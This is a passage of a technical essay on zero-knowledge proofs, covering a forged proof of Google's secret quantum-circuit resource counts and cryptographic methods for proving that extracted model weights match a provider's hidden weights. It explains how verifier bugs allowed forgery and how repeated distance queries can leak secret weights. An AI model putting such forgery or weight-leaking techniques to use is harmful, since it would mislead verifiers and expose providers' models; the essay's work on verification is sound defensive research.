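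Even so, his first version needed 1,288 qubits, which beat only one of Google's circuits. He had to combine two known ways of doing the division to get below 1,175. The finished circuit added points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs, so the part of the program that checked the answers had worked. The errors were in the parts that counted the circuit's resources and decided what qualified as a quantum circuit.

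Ryan could have announced any number of Toffoli gates. A claim of zero would have made any specialist suspicious, but a forged claim of 2 million would have been much harder to catch. The forged proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from a proof of a real improvement.

Google repaired the program and published new proofs with the same limits. The repaired program has a different verification key, so the forgery no longer passes. Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected, which is correct in that the forgery gave no reason to think the circuits were fake. But for two and a half weeks the proof had been much weaker evidence than it appeared, and anyone who believed the gate counts was in effect trusting Google.

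The new version also changed how the program hashes a circuit. Babbush and colleagues state that the circuits are the same as before, but outsiders can't confirm this by comparing the old and new hashes, which would differ even if the circuits were identical. This hardly affects the resource estimate, but it would matter in a dispute about who had something first, because the repaired proof shows only what Google held in April. A claimant who expects to need a date can avoid this problem by settling on a file format before publishing the first hash, or by later proving that both hashes come from the same file.

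Ryan thought the program skipped its safety checks to save money. Every instruction in a zkVM adds to the cost of the proof, and some checks would have run millions of times. Developers of a program that handled billions of weights would have the same incentive to skip checks.

Flaws in a zkVM or its libraries can allow false proofs, as well as mistakes in the checked program. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw, found by an AI auditor, in a code library supplied with another zkVM, OpenVM. It let a dishonest prover fake a common cryptographic check. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* reports two bugs in SP1 itself that together allowed false proofs. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* describes how the security firm OtterSec broke six other systems in March 2026. In those six, the hash that produced the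 challenge left out a value, so a prover could see the challenge before choosing a value to fit it.

A reader of Google's proof therefore has to trust the simulator, the compiler, SP1 and Groth16 instead of Google's word. This is an improvement mainly because experts can inspect all four. Ryan says he found the bugs only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and clear instructions.

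### Two months of secrecy

Schrottenloher (2026) published an open design, with code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's design and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. On 1 June, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher, a French researcher, on matching Google's circuits. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, but Schrottenloher's paper is dated two months after Google's.

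Schrottenloher had worked largely from Google's own publications. Division uses the most resources of any step in adding points, and in an October 2025 paper on a different quantum algorithm, the Google team had explained how to do the underlying multiplication in less space. Gidney admits that the team knew anyone could combine the two and did not expect the secret to last the year.

Others soon improved on Google's circuits. More than a hundred people, most of them working with AI agents, entered the *ECDSA.Fail* contest, which began in late May. By 26 July, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates was less than half as large for their best circuit as for either Google circuit. The contest used an easier version of the task, in which one of the two points is known in advance, but the version adapted for a full attack also beat Google on both qubits and Toffoli gates.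 *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the qubits for the whole attack to 835, but with about 2 billion Toffoli gates. In October, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues used language models to find a new design for the division step (*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, 2026).

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Is the circuit public? |
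|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | no |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | no |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used | yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | yes |

Schrottenloher's paper was also the best confirmation that Google's claim had been plausible. It shows that circuits about the size of Google's exist, and readers can run them without trusting a zkVM, but it can't show that Google held its circuits in March.

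Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why withholding fails. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and he said the contest was a direct result of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And criminals and governments learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten for the details. His opinion deserves some weight because he designed the circuits and had been happy to try the experiment. But his argument is strongest for ideas that other experts can work out themselves.

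### From circuits to weights

Google could write its test because the formula for the correct answer to a point addition is public. The program contained the formula, so anyone could read the program and check that the formula was right. A program that tested stolen weights would need to contain the provider's weights instead, which the claimant can't include because they are secret.

Google's claim was also easier to prove than a claim of weight extraction, because any circuit that adds points correctly within the limits would support its estimate, regardless of the circuit's design or origin. Weights that passed 9,024 tests might still be a good distillation of the model rather than its actual weights.

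Other parts of Google's method would work well for model weights. The checking program can be public even if everything it compares is hidden, so outsiders can search it for mistakes, as Ryan did. A claimant could redraw the test inputs even more easily with weights, because changing the last digit of one weight in a billion changes the file's hash but barely affects the model. A claimant who derives the inputs from the file should therefore run enough tests to make redrawing hopeless, as Google did.

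Withholding may also be more useful for weights than it was for the circuit. Experts rediscovered Google's design by reading and thinking, but to get a particular company's weights they would have to query the model or steal the file. The extraction method is easier to rediscover than the weights. Two teams showed this in 2024, having independently found the same weakness in OpenAI's API. Others would learn from a proof of possession that such a method exists and whom to pressure, just as Gidney warns.

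A provider can fix its API quickly, whereas replacing Bitcoin's cryptography will take years. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that a repair is urgent but can't replace the usual practice of releasing the details once the repair is available. In the 2024 case, OpenAI restricted its API about three months after the researchers notified it. If the details of that attack had stayed secret only as long as Google's circuit did, they would have come out a few weeks before the restriction.

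## Proving that two hidden sets of weights are close

A program that checks extracted weights has to compare two secrets, the claimant's weights and the provider's, and show that they are close without revealing either. Unlike Google's program, it has no public formula to test against. The mathematics does not depend on who runs the proof.

Existing proofs about hidden models mostly don't show that two sets of weights are close. *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for proving which dataset a language model learned from, commits to the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version and proves layer by layer that they are correct, but correct differences can still be large. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that hidden weights reach a stated value of the training objective on public text, but a good distillation might reach the same value.

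An extraction claim requires proof that the two sets of weights differ only slightly. Useful tools come from federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to its weights. The server needs to reject oversized changes, which could sabotage the model, without seeing what any client sent.

### Subtracting two secrets

Subtracting one SHA-256 hash from another reveals nothing about the difference between the files. Federated-learning systems therefore often use Pedersen commitments, which allow this kind of arithmetic. With multiplication modulo 23, as in the earlier example, a commitment to the number $m$ with salt $r$ could be $2^m \cdot 3^r$. A commitment to 5 with salt 4 is then 16, and a commitment to 3 with salt 2 is 3. Dividing 16 by 3 modulo 23 gives 13, which is the commitment to 2 with salt 2. Anyone can use this method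 to turn commitments to two lists of weights into commitments to their differences, without learning any of the weights.

With numbers this small, a cheat could notice that $2^8 = 3$ modulo 23 and use this to open one commitment to several different values. Real systems use groups in which nobody knows how to find such a relation.

Being able to combine commitments also creates a loophole. Suppose the provider has published the commitment 3, and a claimant multiplies it by 6, which is a commitment to 1 with salt 1, to get 18, a valid commitment to 4. The claimant can now truthfully prove that the two hidden numbers differ by only 1, without knowing either of them. A proof about the difference is therefore useless unless it also shows that someone can open the claimant's commitment by itself.

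Federated-learning systems guard against related tricks. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) presents RiseFL, which makes each client prove that it has the numbers it committed to. *Armadillo* (2025), another such system, gives every published commitment its own random challenge, so the proof covers each commitment and not just their product.

### Measuring a distance with random signs

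The total distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. If two models have two weights each, and the weights differ by 3 and 4, the distance is 5. For a real model, the prover would have to square millions or billions of hidden differences. A cheaper method estimates the distance from a few random sums:

1. The prover commits to both sets of weights.
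2. A hash of the commitments determines $m$ random lists of signs, each with one plus or minus for every weight.
3. For each list, the prover adds up all the differences with those signs, commits to the result, which is called a projection, and proves that the sum is right.
4. The prover gives a range proof for each projection, which shows that it lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ without revealing it.

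In the example, the projection is 7, 1, −1 or −7, depending on the signs. The squares are 49 and 1, which average 25, the square of the distance. This works for any number of weights, because the products of different weights' differences are positive as often as negative and so average to zero. The number of projections needed does not depend on the size of the model.

The order of the steps matters because a prover who knew the signs in advance could choose a large difference for which every projection is zero. The verifier could also cheat. In RiseFL, a server that picked the list (1, 0, 0, …) instead of a random one could learn the range of the first number in a client's update. RiseFL therefore derives the lists by hashing a random value from the server together with all the clients' public keys.

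### A test that protects only the honest prover

The fourth step has a serious weakness. The limit $\tau$ has to be high enough that an honest prover, whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$, almost never fails. A standard bound says that one projection exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-\tau^2/2\varepsilon^2}$. To keep the chance of any failure among $m$ projections below $\delta$, the designer can set

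$$\tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}.$$

With 40 projections and a failure rate of 0.5%, this gives $\tau \approx 4.4\,\varepsilon$.

This bound says that large projections are rare when the distance is small. To catch a cheat, the test needs the opposite guarantee, that large projections are common when the distance is too great, and the bound does not provide it. Suppose the true distance is $1.5\,\varepsilon$, half as much again as the prover claims. If the difference is spread over many weights, each projection is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1.5\,\varepsilon$. The limit is then 4.4/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations away, and a projection exceeds it with a probability of only 0.34%. All 40 stay within the limit with probability

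$$(1 - 0.0034)^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

The false claim passes about 87% of the time, so in 500 trials the test would catch it about 63 times. Even at a distance of $2\,\varepsilon$, a false claim passes about a third of the time. Using more projections helps little, because the limit has to rise with them so that an honest prover still passes.

The problem is worse if the two sets differ in only one weight. Every projection then equals plus or minus the distance, so a weight that is wrong by $4.3\,\varepsilon$ always passes, no matter how many projections the test uses.

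Proving one limit on the sum of the squared projections, instead of a separate limit on each projection, fixes this. If the distance is $\varepsilon$, the sum of 40 squares averages $40\,\varepsilon^2$ and exceeds $66.8\,\varepsilon^2$ only 0.5% of the time. If the distance is $1.5\,\varepsilon$, the sum averages $90\,\varepsilon^2$, so it usually exceeds a limit of $66.8\,\varepsilon^2$. Separate limits detect only extreme values, while a limit on the sum also detects when all the projections are somewhat too large.

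The table compares the two tests on a distance of $1.5\,\varepsilon$. Both fail an honest prover at most 0.5% of the time.

| Projections | False claim passes with separate limits | False claim passes with a limit on the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 12% |
| 100 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 49% | practically never |

RiseFL uses the sum of the projections' squares and replaces the random signs with normally distributed random numbers, so that the result does not depend on how the difference is spread over the weights. The client proves that each projection is correct and small enough that its square does not overflow, that each square is correct, and that the squares add up to less than the limit. RiseFL sets this limit high enough that an honest client fails with probability only $2^{-128}$, which also lets some oversized updates through. With 1,000 projections, an update 1.2 times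 the permitted size will very likely pass, but one 1.4 times the permitted size will almost certainly fail.

"Almost certainly" is good enough when a server supplies fresh randomness each time, but not for a published proof whose random numbers come from a hash, because a cheat can change a salt and draw again. With RiseFL's settings, a distance of $1.5\,\varepsilon$ passes roughly once in 600 million attempts, and a well-equipped cheat might be able to make that many. The chance of passing falls below $2^{-128}$ at about $1.8\,\varepsilon$. A published proof with 1,000 projections therefore supports the claim that the distance is below $1.8\,\varepsilon$, but not that it is below $\varepsilon$.

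### Exact proofs and their cost

*Armadillo* proves the bound exactly, using the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the hidden squared distance is 27 and the limit is 50. The gap is 23, which equals $3^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2$. The prover commits to 3, 3, 2 and 1 and proves that their squares and the hidden squared distance add up to 50. If the squared distance were 60, the gap would be −10, which cannot be a sum of four squares because it is negative.

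But proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, where negative numbers wrap around. Modulo 101, −10 is the same as 91, which equals $9^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$, so the false claim would pass. *Armadillo* prevents this with a second, rougher proof that all the hidden numbers are small enough that their squares add up to less than half the prime. In the example, the square of 9 alone is too large.

Exact proofs take a lot of computation. In the RiseFL paper's tests, a client needed 261 seconds for an update of 100,000 numbers with ACORN, which also relies on the four-squares theorem, and 9.3 seconds with RiseFL. For a million numbers, RiseFL took 79 seconds and each client sent 31 megabytes, while ACORN and the two other systems in the comparison ran out of memory. The test computer had a laptop processor and only 16 gigabytes of memory.

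The last layer of OpenAI's ada has about 51.5 million weights. If RiseFL's computing time and communication grew in proportion to the number of weights, a client would need a little over an hour and would send 1.6 gigabytes, mostly separate commitments to each weight. That would be practical for a proof that someone has to produce only once, but a whole model with billions of weights would be much harder.

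When a model has changed in a simple way, a proof can be much shorter. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a change of rank 8 is the product of two matrices that together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. The prover can commit to the two narrow matrices and prove that their product is the difference between the original and fine-tuned matrices.

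Another kind of fine-tuning changes only a few weights. The prover can then commit to a list of the changes and use random multipliers to show that the list accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of weights. If the prover left out even one change, the totals would almost certainly disagree.

Neither shortcut suits extraction. The errors in extracted weights come from measurement and rounding, so they affect nearly every weight and follow no simple pattern. A bound on the total distance instead relies on the errors being small.

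### Allowing for the unknown matrix

A claimant knows an extracted last layer only up to the matrix $\mathbf{G}$, so the proof has to include the alignment:

$$\text{there is a } \mathbf{G} \text{ such that } \|\tilde{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{W}\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ is the extracted layer, $\mathbf{W}$ is the provider's, and the bars stand for the total distance. The witness contains both matrices and $\mathbf{G}$. The public part contains the two commitments, the size of the matrices and $\varepsilon$. The prover would find $\mathbf{G}$ by least squares, as in the 2024 comparison, but does not have to prove that it is the best, because if some $\mathbf{G}$ brings the matrices within $\varepsilon$, the best one brings them at least as close.

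The multiplication takes the most computation, about 53 billion steps for ada (50,257 × 1,024 × 1,024). A general-purpose zkVM such as SP1, which Google used, could run the whole comparison as an ordinary program, but even at one instruction per step, it would have to prove about 13,000 pieces of four million instructions each.

Checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. The prover multiplies the matrices outside the proof, commits to the result $\mathbf{P}$, and then receives a random vector $\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{P}$ really is $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{G}$, then multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by $\mathbf{G}$ and the result by $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ gives the same answer as multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by $\mathbf{P}$. Take the toy model's last layer from the 2024 case as the original, and suppose a claimant has extracted

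$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the random vector (3, 5) by $\mathbf{G}$ gives (−2, 5), and multiplying that by $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ gives (3, 5, 8). Multiplying (3, 5) by $\mathbf{P}$ also gives (3, 5, 8). If a cheating prover had changed the last entry of $\mathbf{P}$ from 1 to 2, multiplying by $\mathbf{P}$ would give (3, 5, 13) instead.

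A wrong $\mathbf{P}$ passes only if its errors cancel for that vector. With random numbers drawn from a range of about $2^{252}$ values, the chance of this is negligible. The check takes about 104 million steps for ada, roughly 500 times fewer than the full product. The result is still a list of 50,257 hidden numbers, each of which has to match. *Armadillo* compresses a similar list into a single number by multiplying the entries by 1, $r$, $r^2$ and so on, where $r$ is another random challenge, and adding up the results.

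*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves equations between committed matrices. It is used to show that small changes to an input cannot change a hidden network's answer, which requires many matrix products. For networks with 2.9 million weights, one processor core produced a proof in about five minutes and checked it in about ten seconds. These times are slightly too low, because the implementation used versions of its components that do not fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the hiding versions would multiply the proving time by only a small constant. A closeness proof for ada would involve nearly 18 times as many weights but only one matrix product.

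### Choosing the threshold

In the 2024 comparison, Carlini and colleagues reported an average error of $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ per weight for ada, and $2 \cdot 10^{-2}$ for random weights. The proof needs the total distance, which is the average error multiplied by the square root of the number of weights. The layer has 51.5 million weights, which gives a multiplier of about 7,174, so the extracted layer was about 3.6 from the real one and the random weights were about 143 away. Aligning the random weights with the real layer would reduce their distance only to about 142.

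A reasonable choice for $\varepsilon$ would be 7.2, or an average error of 0.001 per weight. This is a twentieth of the baseline and twice the measured error, which leaves room for rounding and a slightly worse extraction. A published proof with 1,000 projections would show that the distance was below about 13. If ada's weights are typically about $2 \cdot 10^{-2}$, a matrix at that distance would still account for more than 99% of the squared length of the real one, compared with 2% for random columns.

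The gap is so wide that even the faulty test with separate limits would reject a random matrix. But it would fail to reject closer cases, such as a claimant who extracted the layer badly or is passing off an earlier version of the model.

A fixed threshold such as 7.2 would fail if a provider stored a last layer with weights 100 times smaller and enlarged the hidden vector to compensate. The layer would then have a length of about 1.4, so a matrix of zeros would pass. It is safer to prove that the distance is at most a twentieth of the length of $\mathbf{W}$. The prover can keep that length secret, because the same methods can compare two hidden sums of squares.

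The threshold also has to exclude models that anyone can download. If a provider fine-tuned a public model, the public version's last layer may be very close to the secret one. With a threshold loose enough to admit Llama 2, anyone could have passed as holding miqu. The prover should measure the distance from the secret layer to the last layers of the nearest public models and choose a threshold well below the smallest of these distances.

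A small distance for the last layer also limits the error in the model's answers. If the numbers in ada's hidden vector are typically about 1, the vector's length is about 32, and an error of $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ per weight shifts each logit by about 0.016. This reasoning is harder to extend to a whole network because later layers can magnify an error in an earlier one.

### Rounding and width

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover must convert each weight to fixed-point format by multiplying it by a constant and rounding. With a constant of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, a weight of 0.0213 becomes 1,396. The rounding adds an average error of about $4 \cdot 10^{-6}$ per weight, or 0.03 over all of ada's layer, which is negligible beside 3.6. With a constant of $2^8$, rounding alone would add about 8, and a perfect copy could fail the test. RiseFL uses 16 bits for each number by default,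 and Zhong and colleagues use 14 in nearly all their tests.

Rounding $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ can cause larger errors, because the multiplication may magnify them. If the extracted matrix contains very large numbers, $\mathbf{G}$ has to contain very small ones, and any below $2^{-17}$ would round to zero. The claimant can avoid this by first replacing the extracted columns with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space, since $\mathbf{G}$ can change to compensate. For ada, rounding would then add only about 0.14.

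Multiplying two numbers each scaled by $2^{16}$ gives a result scaled by $2^{32}$. PANDA scales such results back down and proves that it rounded each one correctly, by committing to the remainder and showing that it is smaller than the divisor. Without that proof, a dishonest prover could hide large errors in the rounding. A closeness proof can avoid this rescaling by multiplying $\mathbf{W}$ by another $2^{16}$ before the subtraction.

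The statement must also limit the number of columns in $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$, because a random matrix with 50,257 columns would align perfectly with ada's layer.

Publishing the exact width would fix this. If the width is secret, as it was for the GPT-3.5 models, publishing an upper limit is enough. If the rules allow up to 4,096 columns for a vocabulary of ada's size, the prover can fill the unused columns with zeros, and a random matrix that used all 4,096 would still miss by 96% of the layer's length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 16,384 columns, the figure is 91%. Zhong and colleagues, whose proofs reveal the size of every layer, also suggest adding dummy layers and weights to hide the real dimensions. Padding makes the matrix larger and the proof slower.

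### What a yes-or-no answer reveals

A proof about ada's layer would reveal the size of the vocabulary, the limit on the width, the precision and the threshold, because they are part of the statement being proved. The threshold can also unintentionally reveal the approximate distance, for example if the prover measures 3.59 and then proves that the distance is below 3.6.

Details of the proof can also leak information about the weights. For one step of PANDA, Zhong and colleagues considered having the prover declare which of three cases applied to each neuron. Those declarations would have revealed something about the hidden weights, so they replaced the three cases with a set of conditions that look the same for every neuron.

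Repeating the proof with different thresholds reveals the distance. If readers know that it is between 0 and 143, they can ask whether it is below 72, then whether it is below 36 or 108, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 11 answers determine the distance to within 0.07. A refusal can also reveal information. If a provider proves a match at a threshold of 8 and then declines to try 4, readers can infer that the distance is probably more than 4.

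Revealing the distance between one extracted layer and the original is fairly harmless, and Carlini and colleagues published it. Revealing distances becomes dangerous when a claimant can submit new candidates. Suppose the provider's weights are 3 and 5, and a claimant who doesn't know them submits 1 and 2. The squared distance is 13. The claimant then submits 2 and 2, and the squared distance falls to 10. If $w$ is the first weight, the change is $(2 - w)^2 - (1 - w)^2 = 3 - 2w$. Since the change is −3, $w$ is 3. A third candidate reveals the second weight in the same way. If the distances are exact and computed without alignment, a claimant can recover every weight in a model with one more candidate than there are weights.

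Alignment makes the calculation harder, but the claimant can still find out whether a change moved the candidate closer to the provider's layer. Yes-or-no answers make this much slower, because each carries at most one bit of information. Specifying ada's layer up to $\mathbf{G}$ takes about 50.4 million numbers, so improving each by one binary digit would take at least that many answers. A few answers for one claimant would reveal almost nothing about the weights, but an automated comparison service might give out millions.

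Repeated answers reveal a small secret, such as the model's width, much faster. If the provider proves the match under one limit on the width and then under another, each answer can rule out half of the remaining widths, so seven answers can identify the width among the 121 multiples of 128 between 1,024 and 16,384. The claimant and the provider should therefore agree on the candidate, the threshold and the limit on the width before anyone measures the distance, and the provider should answer only once.

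## Who can run the proof: claimant, provider or both

To prove that two hidden sets of weights are close, a prover has to know both sets and the salts of both commitments. A claimant with an approximate copy knows only one set and one salt. In the earlier example modulo 23, the provider's commitment might be 16 (weight 5, salt 4) and the claimant's 3 (weight 3, salt 2). Anyone can divide 16 by 3 modulo 23 to get 13, which is a commitment to the difference between the weights. But to prove that this difference is small, the prover has to know that it is 2 and that the salts also differ by 2. With numbers of realistic size, the claimant can't work out these differences without the provider's weight and salt.

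Researchers who designed such proofs for other purposes did not face this problem. For example, *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) assumes that the prover fine-tuned the original model and has full access to its weights. In an extraction case, the claimant needs either an exact copy of the weights or the provider's help.

### A claimant with an exact copy

A claimant who holds an exact copy of a weight file can run the proof without anyone's help if the provider has published the file's plain SHA-256 hash. The claimant gives a zero-knowledge proof that they know a file with that hash, called a preimage of the hash. They should include their name in the data that determines the proof's challenge, so that nobody else can present the same proof as their own. Readers have to trust the hash function, the proof system and the provider's word that the hash belongs to the model.

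Proving the hash of a large file takes a lot of computation. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so hashing a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes about 2.2 billion steps, and the proof has to cover all of them. If the provider has published a Merkle root instead, the claimant can prove knowledge of a few randomly chosen blocks and the hashes that connect them to the root. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) uses random blocks in a similar way to let a customer check that a storage company still has their data without downloading it.

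Someone who holds only 90% of the blocks passes 100 random checks with probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003.$$

Someone who holds 99% of the weights passes 37% of the time, and by the $3/N$ rule, catching them with 95% confidence takes about 300 checks. Failing to catch them hardly matters, since someone with 99% of a secret model has already done nearly all the harm the claim is about.

The choice of blocks matters more. If it depended only on a hash of the Merkle root, everyone would know the list in advance, and a thief could pass with just those 100 blocks. If the claimant could change the list by changing a salt, someone with 90% of the file would succeed after about 38,000 attempts. To prevent this, the claimant could announce the claim first and then take the list from a public source of random numbers. Checking about 850 blocks would also work, because it makes the chance of passing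 with 90% of the file smaller than $2^{-128}$.

The method fails if the provider salted its commitment, because the witness then includes the salt, which a copy of the weights doesn't contain. Providers have a good reason to use a salt, since a plain hash would let anyone offered stolen weights check whether they were genuine.

It also fails for an approximate copy, because no block would have the right hash. It fails even for an exact copy if the claimant saved the weights in a different file format and can't reconstruct the original file.

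### The provider as prover

The claimant can send the extracted weights to the provider in private, which leaks nothing to the public. The provider then knows everything the proof requires, and the two sides can proceed as follows:

1. Before any dispute, the provider publishes a salted commitment to the weights of each model version it offers.
2. The claimant publishes a signed and dated commitment to the extracted weights.
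3. The two sides agree on the threshold and the limit on the width.
4. The claimant sends the extracted weights and their salt to the provider in private.
5. The provider checks them against the claimant's commitment, finds the best $\mathbf{G}$, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the two committed matrices are close.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that works in much the same way. A provider commits to its training data and weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. A user can then request any function of the data and weights, such as a check for whether the data contain a certain copyrighted work. The provider publishes the result with a proof that it was computed from the committed data and weights. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and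 $108 for an image classifier. For an extraction claim, the function would also have to take the claimant's weights as a hidden input and check them against the claimant's commitment.

Such a proof would have let readers check OpenAI's private confirmation of 2024. If OpenAI had published commitments to the last layers of ada and babbage before the attack, and Carlini and colleagues had committed to the matrices they extracted, OpenAI could have published a proof for each model. Readers would then not have had to trust the reported errors, and the proofs would have stayed valid after the researchers deleted their data. Readers would still have had to trust that OpenAI had committed to the right weights.

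The provider can't prove a match with weights that are not close to the ones it committed to. But it could help an accomplice fake an extraction by giving them its own layer to commit to, disguised with a random $\mathbf{G}$ and a little noise. Few providers would want to fake a weakness in their own product, but a disloyal employee could do the same.

The fourth step is risky for the claimant because once the provider has the extracted weights, it knows how well the attack works and can fix its API without publishing a proof. The claimant would then have a dated commitment but no evidence of a match.

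### A joint computation that hides both copies

Sometimes the claimant also wants to keep its model secret. If a company accuses a rival of building a product on stolen weights, for example, neither will want to show the other its model. Secure two-party computation lets them calculate a result from both models without revealing either. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances.

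Suppose the provider has the weight 3, the claimant has the weight 4, and they need the product of the two. A helper who knows neither weight gives the provider the random number 7 and the claimant the random number 2. The product of 7 and 2 is 14, which the helper splits at random into 10 for the provider and 4 for the claimant.

1. The provider subtracts 7 from 3 and sends −4 to the claimant. The claimant subtracts 2 from 4 and sends 2 to the provider.
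2. The provider calculates 7 × 2 + 10 = 24.
3. The claimant calculates 4 × (−4) + 4 = −12.
4. The two results add up to 12, which is 3 × 4.

Real systems calculate modulo a large number so that the messages in the first step look completely random. Each party also adds up its own results over the whole model, and the parties combine only the totals, without revealing the results for each weight.

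This is enough to find a distance. The squared distance between (3, 5) and (1, 2) is 34 + 5 − 26 = 13, where 34 and 5 are the sums of each pair's squares and 26 is twice the sum of the products. Each side can calculate its own squares alone, so the two sides need the joint procedure only for the products.

For the 51.5 million weights of ada's last layer, each side would send about 0.4 gigabytes, at 8 bytes per message. Alignment adds little traffic if the helper supplies random matrices instead of single numbers, because the parties can then multiply whole matrices while sending the same amount of data. If the claimant first replaces the extracted columns with perpendicular ones of length 1, a single matrix product gives the best $\mathbf{G}$. The parties must then square about a million hidden numbers, which adds little traffic.

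The comparison needs so little traffic and computation only if a neutral helper supplies the random numbers and both parties follow the rules. Without the helper, the parties have to generate the numbers together, which takes far more traffic or computation, and protection against cheating adds still more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a small image network with such protection could require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. A single comparison should require much less because training repeats its multiplications many times, but nobody appears to have measured how much traffic or computation it takes to compare two hidden language-model layers.

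In theory, two parties can approximate the distance between their weights with very little communication. Indyk and Woodruff, in *Polylogarithmic Private Approximations and Efficient Matching*, gave the first two-party method whose communication grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. They also require that the approximate answer reveal nothing that the exact distance would not, because an approximation could otherwise leak information about single weights in its last digits. *Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* describes a simpler approach, in which each side condenses its weights into a short summary and adds noise, and anyone can estimate the distance from the two summaries. But the noise obscures small distances the most, and an extraction claim is that the distance is small. Neither method deals with the unknown $\mathbf{G}$.

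More seriously, a dishonest provider can enter random numbers instead of its weights, and the computation will then correctly report a large distance. To prevent this, the computation would have to check both inputs against published commitments, which requires more computing. The result also convinces only the two participants unless both sign it. In an ordinary extraction case, the provider might as well run the proof itself, because the joint computation protects the claimant's copy only from the company that owns the original.

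### Examiners and secure hardware

The two sides could also give their files to an examiner, who would align them and report the distance between them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider trusted third parties rarely practical, because the examiner needs strong security, rare expertise and access to trade secrets, and the two sides often can't find someone they both trust. AI companies sometimes give deeper access to a few organisations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, name the independent evaluator METR and the American and British government institutes CAISI and AISI, but add that the level of access varies. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep test questions secret.

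Checking an extraction claim requires less access than a full evaluation, because the examiner needs only the part of the model that the claimant says they have. For ada, that would be a file of about 100 megabytes. If the claim is true, that part is no longer secret. To avoid exposing a layer because of a baseless claim, the examiner could first ask the claimant to demonstrate the method on an open model.

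Secure hardware can take the examiner's place. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a hash of the software it is running, producing what is called an attestation. The claimant and the provider would both read the comparison program, check that the attestation matches it, and send their weights to the enclave over encrypted connections. The program would output yes or no and delete everything else.

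Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 for a different purpose, evaluating a model. It loaded the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave, and two outside organisations loaded secret test questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so one evaluator, the research institute AVERI, had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source. And Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the method requires.

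A comparison of weights would avoid the problem of secret code, because the program would be short and contain no trade secrets. Google's role in the attestation would matter more, because if someone claimed to have extracted Gemini, Google would be vouching for the computer that decided whether the claim was true. The two sides would do better to use another company's cloud.

Computing speed is a minor obstacle. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a model with about 744 billion parameters ran 33–38% slower in an enclave with tools reading its internal activity, and that the usual slowdown is 5–7%. Getting people to agree takes longer than the computation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI staff in which the process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation. The trial used the small public model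 GPT-2 and five rows of test data, and everyone involved was on the same call.

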